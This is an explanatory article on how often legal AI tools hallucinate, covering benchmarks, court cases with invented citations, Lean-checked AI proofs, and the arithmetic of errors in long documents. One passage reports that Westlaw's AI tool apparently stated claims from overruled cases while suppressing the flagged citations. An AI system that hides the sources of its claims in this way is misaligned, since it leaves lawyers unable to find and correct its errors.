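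They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so a true sentence that cited the wrong case counted. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question, or gave no sources for its main claims.

| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
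| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, the share containing hallucinations was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found relevant documents, so a better search engine would do little to prevent these errors.

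All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages abstention, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of retrieval. They also chose hard questions, so the rates do not estimate how often lawyers encountered hallucinations in daily work. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

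Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) later tested other products. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing who had written them. Three specialist products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist products scored 6 points higher on average for the quality of their sources. Answers could also lose points for omissions, so subtracting these scores from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. The selection of products may have raised the scores, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing.

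In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models, on questions about the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code. The best system used GPT-5, a model from 2025, with a search method based on shared words. It hallucinated 1.5% of its claims about data protection, but its answers averaged about 18 claims, and 20% of them had at least one hallucination. For the civil code, the figures were 1.2% of claims and 8% of answers. Das and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if the evidence contradicts it or fails to support it, so some of these claims may be true.

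When the researchers replaced the word-based search with one that compares meanings, the share of GPT-5's answers that contained a hallucination rose from 20% to 36% on data protection and from 8% to 22% on the civil code. The same change improved GPT-4's results. Developers therefore have to test the whole system, since a good model and a good search method can still work badly together.

In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender said that the commercial Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle. In one example, a tool was asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, and its answer misstated the case it cited. One lawyer's experience can't establish an error rate, but it matches the errors that Magesh and colleagues found.

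### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have dealt mostly with a cruder error, citations to cases that don't exist. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would deter other lawyers, but in May 2025 he called that naive.

By then Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had started a database of such incidents. It held 116 cases in May 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases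 involve people representing themselves.

Charlotin logged fewer new cases as 2026 went on, with 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem. Lawyers' use of AI was probably rising at the same time, since a survey that Hicks cites found that 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If so, the rate per filing fell even faster than the count. But the database misses errors that nobody noticed, and courts are more likely to notice an invented case than a misleading summary of a real one.

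A computer can check whether a case exists by looking it up in court records. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for this. Anyone who had used one on the Manhattan brief could have caught the problem before filing. It is much harder for a computer to check whether a real case supports an argument.

### Lean and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the grid's size, and the proofs establish that no such limit holds for the permanent. Both come with versions in Lean, a computer language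 for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies them considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand.

Lean's core is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Suppose a model tries to prove that n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n. A correct proof might treat even and odd n separately, but the model writes "n is even, so the product is even". A tired reader might let this pass, but Lean would reject it because nothing establishes that n is even. The model's confidence and past accuracy don't affect the check.

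A high error rate therefore slows the search for a proof without letting invalid proofs through. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof, the chance that 1,000 attempts include at least one is 99.996%, and Lean can identify it. Piad Morffis is right that tools leave a model's randomness in place, but here the randomness is useful because it makes the attempts differ. A legal model could also write 1,000 different answers, but without a similar checker nobody would know which to trust.

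Lean can also verify proofs far too long for a person to check. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's models. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take about 200 days.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For convenience, Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0, so Lean will accept a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, by taking x to be 0. In ordinary mathematics there is no such number. Every step of the proof is valid, but the statement means something different from what most readers would assume. To know what Lean has certified, a person must read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

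Lean also does not check the accompanying paper, which is written in ordinary English. Aaronson expects people who deny that AI could solve such problems to seize on slight differences between the paper and the formal proof. Such differences do not invalidate the formal proof, but the paper could still contain a false sentence.

### Why law and medicine have no equivalent

Even the standard of correctness for a legal claim is hard to write down. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a claim's reliability depends on whether a source supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. To check a claim, a program would need all of this in a formal language, along with rules for resolving conflicts between sources. Judges also change the law, and some questions have no settled answer until a court decides them.

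The difficulty in medicine is different. A program can compare a prescribed dose with a table of limits, but no one can deduce from a textbook alone whether the drug will help a particular patient, because that depends on the diagnosis and on the patient's body.

Programs can still check parts of a legal or medical answer, such as whether a quotation appears in its source, but developers have to be careful about what happens when an answer fails a check. Westlaw flags cases that courts have overruled. Magesh and colleagues found that its AI tool stated propositions from such cases without citing them. They suspected that the tool wrote the statements first and then suppressed the flagged citations. If so, the check left the errors in place and removed the citations that would have helped a lawyer find them.

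### The risk in a document with fifty claims

A low error rate per claim can still produce an unreliable document. Suppose a legal memo or a patient's treatment plan contains 50 claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A check that catches 90% of errors lowers the error rate per claim to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one error to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. To lower that chance to 1%, the check would have to catch about 98% of errors.

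Real errors are often not independent. Ten claims in a memo may all be wrong because they rest on the same overruled case. If all 50 claims were either true together or false together, the chance of any error would be only 1%, but an error would make every claim in the memo false. The average is half a false claim per document whether the errors are independent or linked in this way.

The results from Das and colleagues show roughly how much this matters. For their best system on data protection questions, the independence formula predicts an error in about 24% of answers, close to the 20% they found. For a system that used a small Llama model on the civil code, it predicts 70%, but they found 46%. Its errors were bunched into fewer answers, and differences in answer length may also explain part of the gap.

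Checks can also overlap, which makes a system with several safeguards less safe than it looks. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are wrong, and that 80% of these errors are invented cases and 20% are misreadings of real ones. A reviewer catches every invented case and half the misreadings, or nine errors in ten. The firm then adds a retrieval system that prevents all the invented cases but none of the misreadings, which cuts the error rate before review to 0.2%. If the two safeguards worked independently, the reviewer would still catch nine errors in ten, leaving a rate of 0.02% and a 1% chance that a 50-claim memo contains an error. But only misreadings are left, and the reviewer catches half of them. The final rate is therefore 0.1% and the memo's risk is about 5%, the same as without retrieval.

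Busy people may catch fewer than nine in ten errors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that those from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, although nonexistent references are among the easiest errors to check for.

If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends six minutes checking each of 50 claims, the check takes five hours and costs $1,500. If 1% of the claims are wrong and the lawyer catches nine in ten errors, the check catches 0.45 errors on average, at about $3,300 per error. That is cheap if the error would lose a case or lead to a dangerous dose, but expensive for a list of cases to read first. The check costs less if the lawyer verifies only the claims on which the conclusion depends and uses a program to confirm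 that each case exists.

People also make mistakes without AI. In Vals AI's test, lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI scored 71% for accuracy, according to a Business Wire press release from Alexi, whose own product scored 80%. The lawyers' answers were shorter and probably lost points for omissions, which are not false statements. The lawyers still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI thinks their advantage was in context, judgement and comparing the laws of several jurisdictions. A firm that gives up the tool therefore gets a different mix of errors and still has to pay someone to check the work.
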